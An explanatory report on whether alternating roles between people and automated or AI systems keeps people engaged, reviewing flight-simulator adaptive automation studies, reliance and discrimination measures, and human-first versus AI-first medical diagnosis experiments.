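# Humans and AI taking turns: whether alternating roles keeps people engaged

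## What it means for people and AI to take turns, and how engagement is measured

Many systems that combine a person with an AI divide the work into turns. A pilot flies the takeoff and hands the cruise to the autopilot. A doctor reads a scan and then looks at what the software found. A programmer writes an instruction, and a coding agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step programming tasks by itself) does the rest. People who design such systems often hope that taking regular turns will keep a person attentive, maintain their skills and help them notice when the AI goes wrong. But the turns may become a formality, with the person approving whatever the AI produces.

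The practical question is whether taking regular turns keeps people thinking, or whether they eventually approve the AI's work without thinking it through anyway. Researchers have tested this in settings ranging from 1990s flight simulators to 2026 coding agents. Their answers depend a good deal on what alternates and what they count as engagement.

### Who is in whose loop

These arrangements are usually called *human in the loop*, meaning that a person takes some part in a process that an automated system also carries out. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a typical definition, an approach that keeps "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", and calls it so vague as to be practically meaningless. The paper objects that vendors and commentators use the phrase to reassure, without specifying what the person sees, when they can step in,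 or whether stepping in changes anything. This objection seems fair, because the definition would include a person who presses "approve" four hundred times a day without reading.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems called human in the loop should be called *AI in the loop*. They distinguish the two by who makes the decision. A video recommender is human in the loop in their strict sense because the AI chooses what to show and a person occasionally corrects it. In their contrasting example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury, and software flags the diabetes. The physician may keep the prescription because the patient is in acute pain, or change it because the patient never mentioned the condition. This is AI in the loop because treatment would go ahead without the software. Natarajan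 and colleagues think the two kinds of system need different tests. Accuracy scores suit the recommender reasonably well, but testing the physician's system requires examining the physician's decisions and the patient's health.

Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, apply the same contrast to AI agents. The person is involved all the time while an AI only advises, but once it can act, the person takes a turn only when risk, uncertainty or a company rule triggers one. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated human approval of similar actions may indicate that an organisation can safely automate them. That inference holds only if the person checked the actions, because someone who approves everything unread leaves the same log.

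### Trading control and sharing it

Engineers had more precise terms for this well before current AI. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) takes two definitions from Thomas Sheridan, a pioneer in the study of human-machine systems. *Sharing of control* means that a person and a machine work on the same function at the same time, as with power steering or a lane-keeping system that adds a little torque while the driver steers. *Trading of control* means that they are responsible for the same function at different times, and control passes between them.

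Inagaki's example of trading is airliner navigation, which has a lateral part (the track over the ground) and a vertical part (climb and descent). Pilots usually handle both during takeoff. During the climb, they may keep the lateral part and let the automation manage the vertical. They often hand over both during cruise and may take back one or the other during descent. If each function had to stay with one party for the whole flight, the designer could automate neither part, only the lateral, only the vertical, or both, and none of these options is practical. The allocation therefore has to specify who does what *and when*, which raises the question of who should decide when control switches.

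Trading is turn-taking in the ordinary sense, but it can leave the human with little to do. During cruise, the pilot's role is to watch, possibly for hours. This can lead to *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants and so missing its failures.

Sheridan and William Verplank also introduced the standard ten-point scale of *levels of automation* in 1978. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the human. A coding agent that asks permission before every command works at level 5. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters for engagement because at level 6 the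 computer goes ahead even if the person has stopped paying attention.

In *mixed-initiative interaction*, a looser arrangement, either the person or the system may start, interrupt or hand over the next step. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out design principles for it in 1999. His prototype scanned incoming email for signs of a meeting request. It compared the likely benefit of helping with the harm of a wrong guess to choose whether to open the calendar, ask first, or leave the user alone.

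### Four things that can alternate

"Taking turns" covers at least four different arrangements:

- **Who acts.** One party operates the controls or makes the move while the other watches, as with the airliner.
- **Who answers first.** Both judge the same case, and the order varies. In a *human-first* workflow the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, and in an *AI-first* workflow the AI commits before seeing the person's. Order matters because of *anchoring*, the pull that an answer seen first exerts on a later judgement, whether the later judge is a person or an AI.
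- **Who sets the direction and who carries it out.** One party decides what should happen next and the other does it. Usually the person directs, but nothing in the arrangement requires that.
- **Who produces and who reviews.** One party drafts, and the other corrects, approves or sends back.

Real systems mix these. A programmer who tells an agent to fix a bug and then reads the patch has set the direction and reviewed the result but done none of the repair. *Delegation*, letting the AI act before the person has seen its output, is also different from *adoption*, accepting output the person has already seen. Someone can choose sensibly which tasks to delegate and still accept every output.

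Researchers on AI-assisted decisions have explored rather little of this range. Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, reviewed 105 articles from 2013 to June 2023 and coded 131 sequences of interaction in them. In 67 of these, just over half, the person saw the problem and the AI's answer together and then decided. In 28 the person gave a preliminary answer before seeing the AI's. In 25 the person had to ask for the AI's help. When the request was for the AI's solution itself, it was nearly always a compulsory step, and in only three cases could people choose to do without. In 16 sequences the AI supplied side information, such as a risk score, in place of an answer. Users could adjust the AI's output in nine, and one party could delegate to the other in nine. Only six contained a dialogue in which the AI asked for information and the person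 supplied it over several exchanges. (One sequence could contain several patterns, so the counts add up to more than 131.)

In the most common designs, people did little more than supervise the AI's predictions. The review left out robots and games, and it ends before most experiments with chat assistants, so real back-and-forth is surely more common now. But much of what researchers believe about human reliance on AI still comes from experiments in which all the person did was accept or reject one answer.

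### Three measures of engagement, and why self-report is weaker

In this report, a person is engaged when their own judgement affects the result. The opposite is *passive deference*, which means accepting the AI's output at about the same rate whether it is right or wrong. An experimenter can look for engagement in three places.

One measure of engagement is what the person contributes during the task, such as the moves they make, the instructions they write, and how much the final text differs from the AI's first draft. This is probably popular because software logs make it easy to collect. But how much a person does may not reflect how carefully they judge the AI's work. For example, a writer may reword ten sentences of an AI draft without correcting its one false claim.

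Another measure of engagement is how many of the AI's errors the person catches. This is the most direct test of deference, but the experimenter must know the right answers and include enough cases where the AI is wrong. Experimenters often arrange a higher error rate than users would see in practice, which may lead people to check more than they otherwise would.

The last measure is what the person can still do once the AI is off, ideally compared with people who never had it. Only this measure shows whether the person has kept the skill. It takes more time and needs a control group, but good performance *with* an AI is a poor substitute. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers that 667 people gave to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot, and estimated each person's ability in both conditions.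 The two abilities overlapped, but solo ability left at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained. Some people who did well with the chatbot were not especially good without it.

People are bad at judging how involved they were, so simply asking them is an unreliable way to measure engagement. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared 52 people's descriptions of their chatbot use with their donated chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use, and as a group they underestimated how often they asked the AI subjective personal questions. In the experiments of *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people misremember which ideas and texts from an earlier session they produced alone and which they produced with AI support, so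 a writer may claim authorship in good faith and still be wrong.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) identify a further problem with trust questionnaires in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. People may rely on a system they distrust because their job requires it, or trust one they have never assessed. They are just as sceptical of simple agreement rates. If an AI is usually right, a person who merely complies will often agree with it and score well, but neither the agreement rate nor the score will show that the person was merely complying. They prefer to define reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

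### Discrimination

A single subtraction captures that ability:

*discrimination = share of the AI's correct answers that the person accepts − share of its incorrect answers that the person accepts*

Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell signals from noise, calls the two shares the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A score of 1 means that the person accepts everything that is right and rejects everything that is wrong. A score of 0 means that the person either defers passively or rejects indiscriminately.

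In an invented example, an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Person A accepts 76 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. Both shares are 0.95, so A's discrimination, the difference between them, is 0. Person B accepts 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, so B's discrimination is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Both people took 100 turns, so they would look the same in a log of turns.

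The table adds two more people and shows the final score each would reach if every case had only two possible answers, so that rejecting one meant choosing the other.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Discrimination | Final score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Person A | 76 | 19 | 0 | 77 |
| Person B | 72 | 8 | 0.50 | 84 |
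| Person C | 56 | 4 | 0.50 | 72 |

Person A's occasional vetoes are no better than random, and they lower the score below what the AI would have achieved alone. Person C discriminates exactly as well as B but is far more suspicious, so C rejects 24 right answers and gets the lowest score of all. Discrimination therefore measures whether a person is using judgement. Whether that judgement improves the outcome also depends on how readily the person accepts advice in general and on how good the AI is.

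Discrimination scores can be low in practice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. The published override rates imply that participants accepted about 72% of its correct advice and 61% of its incorrect advice, a discrimination of 0.11. The researchers also compared several ways of presenting the advice. With one design, people followed 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of incorrect advice, a discrimination of 0.12. With another, they followed 77.4% of correct advice and overrode 35.4% of incorrect advice, a discrimination of 0.13. The second design made people follow the AI more often but barely changed how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

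*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) looked more narrowly at cases in which the AI contradicted the person's own judgement, across ten datasets from fields such as medical diagnosis and the detection of false news. People adopted 34% of the contradicting advice when it was correct and 20% when it was incorrect, a difference of 0.14. They mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right.

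The measure becomes less precise as AI improves because it depends on the AI making errors. B's false-alarm rate is based on 20 errors, so accepting one more would change the score by 0.05. If the AI were right 98 times in 100, there would be only two errors, too few to say much about one person. An experimenter would then have to run far more trials or plant mistakes. The formula also does not apply to work with no agreed right answer, such as an essay or a business plan, unless the experimenter uses a substitute such as planted factual errors.

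### What experiments on combined performance have found

Most experiments on people working with AI measure the quality of the joint result rather than engagement. The best-known summary, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

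Passive deference cannot explain all of that loss. When the AI is stronger at a task, a person who accepted all its answers would match its score, and the difference would be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues found −0.54 in those cases, which means that people were overruling the AI, often wrongly. When the human was stronger, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). One experiment in their collection shows both patterns with the same interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, which would make it harder for people to use their turn well when the AI is stronger.

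These results mostly cover one kind of turn-taking, since in more than 95% of the systems the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code the studies, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35. Experiments that divided some of the labour between human and AI tended to show better results. The team treats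 this as a lead for new experiments, since those studies may differ in other ways too.

Conversation also seems to work differently from one-way advice. In the data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, people who talked a question through with a chatbot improved by 16 points with a weak model and 24 with a stronger one, and they improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset of 1,621 people, those with AI help saw a fixed recommendation with an explanation, and they did worse than unassisted people on every item the AI got wrong. This contrast is the most encouraging result here for turn-taking, but the two datasets cover different people and different questions, so the dialogue may not be the cause. Both chatbots are also well behind current ones.

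The largest gap in the evidence concerns change over time. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session, with a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. The ten studies that gave feedback tended to report better joint performance, particularly when the AI also explained itself. Only three of those ten tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. Thirty trials in one sitting are enough to identify someone who defers to the AI from the start, but probably too few to identify someone whose checking lapses after an hour.

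## Giving an automated task back to the operator in flight simulators

A pilot who hands a task to the autopilot still has to monitor it. According to *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), automation turns the task into an additional, compulsory monitoring task, and people are poor at monitoring for long. Complacency makes them miss failures, and when they notice one, they are often slow to take over because they have lost track of what the system was doing. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In the early 1990s, some of them began to test giving the task back to the person from time to time as a remedy.

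People can respond more slowly after even short periods of inactivity. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes to speed, altitude, heading or flaps followed a rule. Changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The longer people had waited, the more slowly they responded, and the less they had looked around the display just before the change. The analysis left out the roughly 10% of trials with no response, so it may understate the problem.

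### Complacency and unchanging automation

Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist then at the Catholic University of America, led much of the early work. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) studied what makes people complacent. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulator on a computer screen. They kept the aircraft on course with a joystick and managed its fuel by hand, while software monitored four engine gauges and corrected any that went out of range. Sixteen such faults occurred every ten minutes. When the software missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

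For some participants the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For the others its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After 40 minutes the people with alternating reliability were catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed. Those with constant reliability still caught few of them, although both groups had done equally well when they watched the gauges without automation.

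Among the people with constant reliability, those with the worse software needed to step in seven times every ten minutes and those with the better software only twice, yet both missed failures to a similar degree. This counts against the idea that regular participation keeps people watchful. Drawing on the work of psychologist Ellen Langer, the team suggested that people form a fixed attitude to a device early on and stop revising it if the device always behaves the same way. When the automation stopped working altogether in the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the variable-reliability group.

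Software that misses between an eighth and nearly half of all faults is much less reliable than anything an airline would install. The team thought complacency could also limit performance when software is at least 99% reliable, but did not test this.

### Switching every ten minutes

*Adaptive automation* moves tasks between person and machine during operation as circumstances change, whereas conventional automation fixes the division of tasks in advance. It is a form of trading of control in which a rule determines when to trade. Its advocates in the late 1980s expected it to keep pilots involved, preserve their skills and even out their workload. Hardly anyone had tested these claims when the US Navy funded a series of experiments.

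One of the main design choices is how often control switches. In a *short cycle*, manual and automatic control alternate frequently. In a *long cycle*, the task is automated for long periods and returns to the person only briefly in between. Skill loss seems more likely with long cycles because the person goes longer without practice.

Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in another report in the *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* series, tested a short cycle on 24 people who were not pilots, most of them students. There were three tasks to do at once:

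- **Tracking:** use a joystick to hold a drifting aircraft symbol in the centre of a window.
- **Monitoring:** press a key when one of four engine gauges went out of range, which happened four times every ten minutes.
- **Fuel management:** keep two tanks at 2,500 gallons each while both drained at 800 gallons a minute, by switching on pumps that sometimes failed.

In each 30-minute session, participants did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then the software took over one task for ten minutes, and then they did all three by hand again. They completed four sessions over two days. One group of six always handed over tracking, another monitoring, and a third fuel management. A fourth group of six had no automation and spent the middle ten minutes on an unrelated reaction-time test. Every switch came at a fixed time, so the study simulated the output of an adaptive system without building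 one.

The team wanted participants to remain responsible for the automated task, because removing it would obviously make the other two easier, so it programmed four small deviations into each automated period. For example, the aircraft symbol might drift slowly off centre and back, or the software might take ten seconds to reset a gauge instead of the usual four. Participants did not have to act on the deviations, only count them silently, and the experimenters asked for the count after the first and last of the four sessions. People reported 50% of the deviations in tracking, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management, or about 40% overall. The share rose from roughly 30% after the first session to nearly 60% after the last, probably because people who had been asked once expected to be asked again.

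Parasuraman and colleagues regarded 40% as evidence of adequate supervision. This seems generous, because more than half of the deviations went unreported, and a count cannot show which ones a person saw or whether they guessed.

The table shows average changes in performance. The middle column compares the automated period with the manual period before it, for the tasks people still did by hand. The right-hand column compares the second manual period with the first.

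| | While another task was automated | After the return to manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 15.9% lower | 5.6% lower |
| Time to respond to a faulty gauge | 18.9% shorter | 8.4% shorter |
| Faulty gauges detected | 7.8% more | 3.6% fewer |
| Fuel-level error | 7.4% lower | 4.6% lower |

The gains from automation were statistically reliable only in the first session. After that, people got better at handling all three tasks by hand but improved little or not at all in the automated periods, so the advantage shrank. A performance ceiling could not fully explain this, because people could still have responded faster to faulty gauges. The team suspected that the cause was its training, which had covered only manual control, and suggested teaching people to supervise an automated task while doing others.

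The study found no statistically significant changes in performance after the return to manual control, but with six people in each group it could easily have missed a small effect. The scores were also averages over ten minutes, which would hide a brief lapse in the first few seconds after a handover, and those seconds may be the ones that matter in an aircraft.

A larger limitation is that no group watched the same task under continuous automation, so the study can't show whether switching made people more attentive. It does suggest that frequent switching is fairly harmless.

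### Ten minutes of manual control after forty of watching

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, supplied the missing comparison. Participants again handled tracking and fuel management by hand while software looked after the engine gauges and occasionally failed. The experiment lasted 90 minutes, in three sessions of 30, and went as follows:

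1. For the first 40 minutes the engine task was automated for everyone. All groups had a low probability of detecting the automation's failures.
2. For the next 10 minutes, in the middle of the second session, one group took the engine task back and did it by hand. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had so far fallen short of a set standard took it back. Control groups carried on with the automation.
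3. For the last 40 minutes the engine task was automated for everyone again.

Both groups that followed a switching rule detected significantly more failures in the final stage than they had before. A short period of doing the task by hand made people better at monitoring it afterwards. This is some of the more direct evidence that taking a turn can improve attention during the other party's turn.

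Parasuraman and colleagues called the fixed schedule "model-based" because it relied on a general expectation about operators, not on how each individual was doing. The performance-triggered schedule has the advantage of leaving alone people who are already monitoring well. But the fixed schedule also worked, and it is simpler because the system does not need to track which failures a person has missed. Its result is also easier to interpret because it did not select people by their performance. When an experimenter selects people at a low point, some of them will improve anyway by chance.

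The experiment doesn't show why the ten minutes helped. Handling the gauges may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or the change of routine may have made them more alert. A group that spent the ten minutes on some other activity would have helped separate these explanations.

The study also tracked the improvement for only 40 minutes, so it does not show whether the improvement would last until the next day, or whether people would respond as well to the tenth return of a task as to the first. It does not show what would happen with experienced crews in real aircraft either, who may have trusted an autopilot for years and may go months without seeing it fail.

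### What should trigger a switch

The 1996 schedules represent two of four kinds of trigger that researchers have proposed.

The simplest trigger is an event in the outside world. For instance, a fighter's computer might take over some functions when the number of targets on the radar rises. Designers can build this without measuring the pilot, but they have to assume that the event overloads everyone, and some pilots may be coping well.

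A trigger can instead be based on the operator's performance. This adapts to the individual, but it reacts only after performance has dropped. It also works badly with highly automated systems, because the operator rarely does anything the computer can measure.

Body signals such as heart rate, pupil size or brain activity avoid that difficulty because sensors can record them continuously, even from someone who is only watching. Inagaki notes that the sensors can be expensive or too sensitive to momentary fluctuations, and that not all operators will welcome constant monitoring.

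The last option is a model that predicts when a person will be overloaded. In one such model, attention consists of several separate resources, so two speech tasks interfere with each other more than a spoken task and a visual one. A good model could warn of overload before performance suffers, but it can only be as good as the theory behind it, and a cockpit may need many such models.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 experiments published since 2000 that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. Triggers that followed the operator's state gave the strongest gains, event triggers came next, and performance triggers had the smallest and least consistent effects. Performance triggers often take a task away from an operator who has slipped, and Johnson notes that people can find this frustrating or worry about it. In the 1996 experiment the trigger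 gave people a task back, which may feel quite different and could explain why this ranking seems to conflict with that result.

### Who should decide

Designers also disagree about whether the person or the machine should make the switch. One school, called *human-centred automation*, holds that the operator must always have the final say over who does what. Its supporters argue this partly on principle and partly because a computer that reallocates tasks may fail, which means the operator would have to monitor its decisions on top of everything else.

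The engineer William Rouse, who helped to develop adaptive automation in the 1970s, argued that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare to ask for it. Anyone with time to instruct and supervise an aid could probably manage the task without one. Sometimes there is no time to ask. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up and flies the manoeuvre itself if the pilot does not respond.

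The experiments that Inagaki collected gave mixed results on letting people choose when to automate a task. In a 1991 experiment, people managed their resources more efficiently when they chose when to automate a tracking task. In a 1994 experiment, leaving the choice to people appeared less beneficial when workload could change suddenly. In a third, tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. Inagaki and two colleagues also simulated an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. The work finished soonest when the computer went ahead unless the operator vetoed it in time, but the operator's workload was lowest when the computer acted first and reported afterwards.

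These arguments mostly concern an overloaded person who needs to hand work to a machine. Keeping someone engaged requires handing work back to a person who has too little to do. The case for leaving that decision to the operator looks weaker, because someone whose attention has drifted is unlikely to notice and ask for the engine gauges back. However, Johnson cites experiments in which people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the switching.

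One compromise is to let the system switch by default but allow the operator to overrule it. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* reports that such a hybrid improved performance in simulated robotic-arm tasks. A fixed timetable like the one from 1996 also avoids much of the dispute, since nobody has to judge the operator's state in the moment.

### Switching on brain signals and on distraction

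Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, built a system that returned work to people when their brain activity suggested they were losing vigilance. Fourteen professional Italian air traffic controllers each supervised two simulated 45-minute periods of traffic at Munich airport. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, a computer checked the controller's brain signals every five minutes. If vigilance had been mostly low, the controller had to issue speed and altitude instructions by hand and resolve conflicts, and if it had been mostly high, the automation took over these tasks again.

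The vigilance score fell by 49.9% over the session with constant automation and by 21.4% with switching. Controllers spent about 60% of the time in the "low vigilance" state with constant automation, compared with 39% with switching. They also looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner with switching.

These are large differences, and the participants were experts. But the same brain signals triggered the switches and supplied the main result, so the study is better evidence that the system could change its own score than that controllers would have caught more errors. Di Flumeri and colleagues had no measure of controllers' performance, because the controllers had almost nothing to do under full automation. The lower level of automation also highlighted aircraft that the controller had not looked at for a while and displayed questions about the traffic, which might have raised vigilance without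 any change in who did the work. The team acknowledged that a comparison with randomly timed switching was still needed. Without one, there is no evidence that timing the switches by brain signals worked better than switching on a fixed schedule.

Returning control because someone is inattentive can also go badly. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*, tested 31 drivers in a simple simulator. Six times in each drive, they had to change a CD when they heard a beep, which meant looking away from the road. They drove under three arrangements, in one of which they always steered. In the "backup" arrangement, they steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then the car took over. In the "forced" arrangement, the car steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then they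 had to take over.

Forcing the operator to take back a task resembles what some carmakers do. If a driver fails to supervise a partly automated car, the car warns them and eventually hands back control. Carmakers hope this will teach drivers to keep their eyes on the road.

Drivers in the forced arrangement seemed to look away slightly more than those who always steered. While steering, they were typically 0.71 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.55 metres for constant manual driving and 0.42 metres with the backup. Their largest error was typically 3.14 metres, compared with 1.67 metres with the backup. Twenty-two of the 31 drivers liked the backup best, eight preferred to steer throughout, and one chose the forced arrangement.

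Part of the poor steering came from the equipment. The steering wheel was disconnected while the car drove itself, so it could be at the wrong angle when control came back. The drives also lasted under six minutes, which gave the threat of losing the automation little time to change anyone's habits. The backup did little to keep drivers engaged, since they used it to concentrate on the CDs. In the 1996 flight simulator experiment, people took back a task at a scheduled time and had ten minutes to settle into it, whereas the drivers had to steer immediately, at the moment when they were least able to.

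### How well people take over now

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured how people perform when automation fails and they have to step in. They trained 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task, where the main job was to spot conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would pass too close to each other. Half of the students then worked with automation that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. The other half had a more limited aid that highlighted all pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, so these students still had to judge whether a pair would conflict and act if so. Both systems failed on the same six of 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions.

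The two groups did not differ reliably in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, but students with the fuller automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them. Students with the limited aid raised more false alarms. Neither group took turns with the automation. Students with the limited aid did part of the job all the time, which is closer to sharing control than to trading it, and this seems to have kept them readier to act than watching did. Sharing control this way may be an alternative to handing whole tasks back and forth.

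The team also asked students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10, to see whether a system could predict a poor takeover. For each point that students rated their workload above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. For each extra point of fatigue, they were 1.40 times less likely. If this holds more widely, a system that returns work to people because they are tired will often return it when they are less able to handle it.

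But these ratings are not yet a sound basis for a trigger. People detected missed conflicts better when their trust was higher than usual, whereas an earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down. The earlier results on fatigue also did not replicate. The participants in both experiments were students, and Griffiths and colleagues call for tests with experts in more realistic settings.

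Across the 35 experiments that Johnson pooled, adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and measures of safety, such as detecting critical events and recovering from failures, by about 0.30. The plausible range for the safety gain is from almost nothing (0.05) to a fairly substantial effect (0.55). None of the experiments measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, and only two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between the adaptive and fixed automation groups, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation. Advocates in the 1980s expected changing roles to preserve manual skill, but there is still very little evidence on whether it does.

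## Whether the doctor or the AI answers first in medical diagnosis

In the flight simulators, one party did a task while the other watched. In medical diagnosis, a doctor and an AI can both judge the same case and alternate who answers first. A hospital can change this order by changing what its software displays and when, without a better AI or more staff, so this is an attractive way to keep doctors thinking, if it works.

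### The argument for the doctor going first

A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. If they differ, at least one is wrong, so the doctor has a reason to recheck the evidence. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may never form a separate opinion. They may look for signs that fit the AI's diagnosis and stop after finding a few.

Wrong suggestions can mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy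 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment did not vary whether the radiologist or the AI answered first, so it does not show whether changing the order would reduce these errors.

*When AI Becomes the First Consultant* recommends that medical trainees interpret the case and list possible diagnoses before using AI to challenge their reasoning. The article presents this as a conceptual proposal, without experimental support.

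Going first could also backfire. A doctor who has written down a diagnosis may defend it, as people mostly did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. The doctor might then anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's.

### Veterinary radiologists and their second turn

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran an early test with professionals doing familiar work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, which is AI-first in practice because they had its answer before forming their own. The other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it.

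The radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI. They marked 65% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 71% in the AI-first group. The gap came mostly from less serious findings. For critical ones, which need immediate care, the rates were nearly equal (65% and 67%).

Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI slightly less often, whether it was right or wrong. This is clearest for the findings on which experts are least likely to dispute the correct answer. On those findings, the human-first group agreed with 94% of the AI's correct calls and 34% of its incorrect ones, compared with 96% and 38% for the AI-first group. Discrimination, the difference between the two rates, was 0.60 for the human-first group and 0.58 for the AI-first group, so answering first hardly improved radiologists' ability to tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

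This may be because the human-first group rarely changed its answers on its second turn. Its members changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, as returning to a task after an interruption does. They also cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse their decisions.

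The AI-first group seemed more engaged with the AI's output in some ways. When these radiologists marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the human-first group. They also found the AI useful for 36% of the images, compared with 17% in the human-first group. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. These differences are rough estimates because the groups had only 8 and 11 people and the threshold for statistical significance was looser than usual.

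### Other comparisons of order

The best support for human-first work comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while they diagnosed. Some received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, some received it with the case, and some received none. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate and had the most realistic confidence in their answers, while those without AI did worst. The physicians who went first also worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, they were better than the AI-first group at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. Thinking aloud may have encouraged them to consider AI reasoning they might otherwise have clicked past, although physicians in every group thought aloud.

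Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found that doctors can end up closer to the AI when they answer first. They tested PULSE, an AI that combines a medical language model with a search of the research literature, on 82 difficult cases in endocrinology (the treatment of hormone disorders). Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then revised their answers with PULSE. Three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) saw its output from the start.

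Accuracy was similar in both arrangements. The specialists who went first named the right diagnosis as their top choice in 48% to 56% of cases, compared with 45% to 60% for those who had PULSE from the start. But the doctors' final diagnoses correlated more strongly with PULSE's when the doctors went first (0.72 to 0.88) than when they had PULSE from the start (0.29 to 0.60).

This is the reverse of what Fogliato and colleagues found. One possible reason is the gap in accuracy between the doctors and the AI. PULSE was right on 57% of the cases and junior specialists working alone on only 35%, so a specialist unsure about a rare disease had good reason to switch to its answer. The veterinary radiologists were already nearly as accurate as their AI. The result may also reflect the habits of a few individuals, since different doctors worked in each arrangement.

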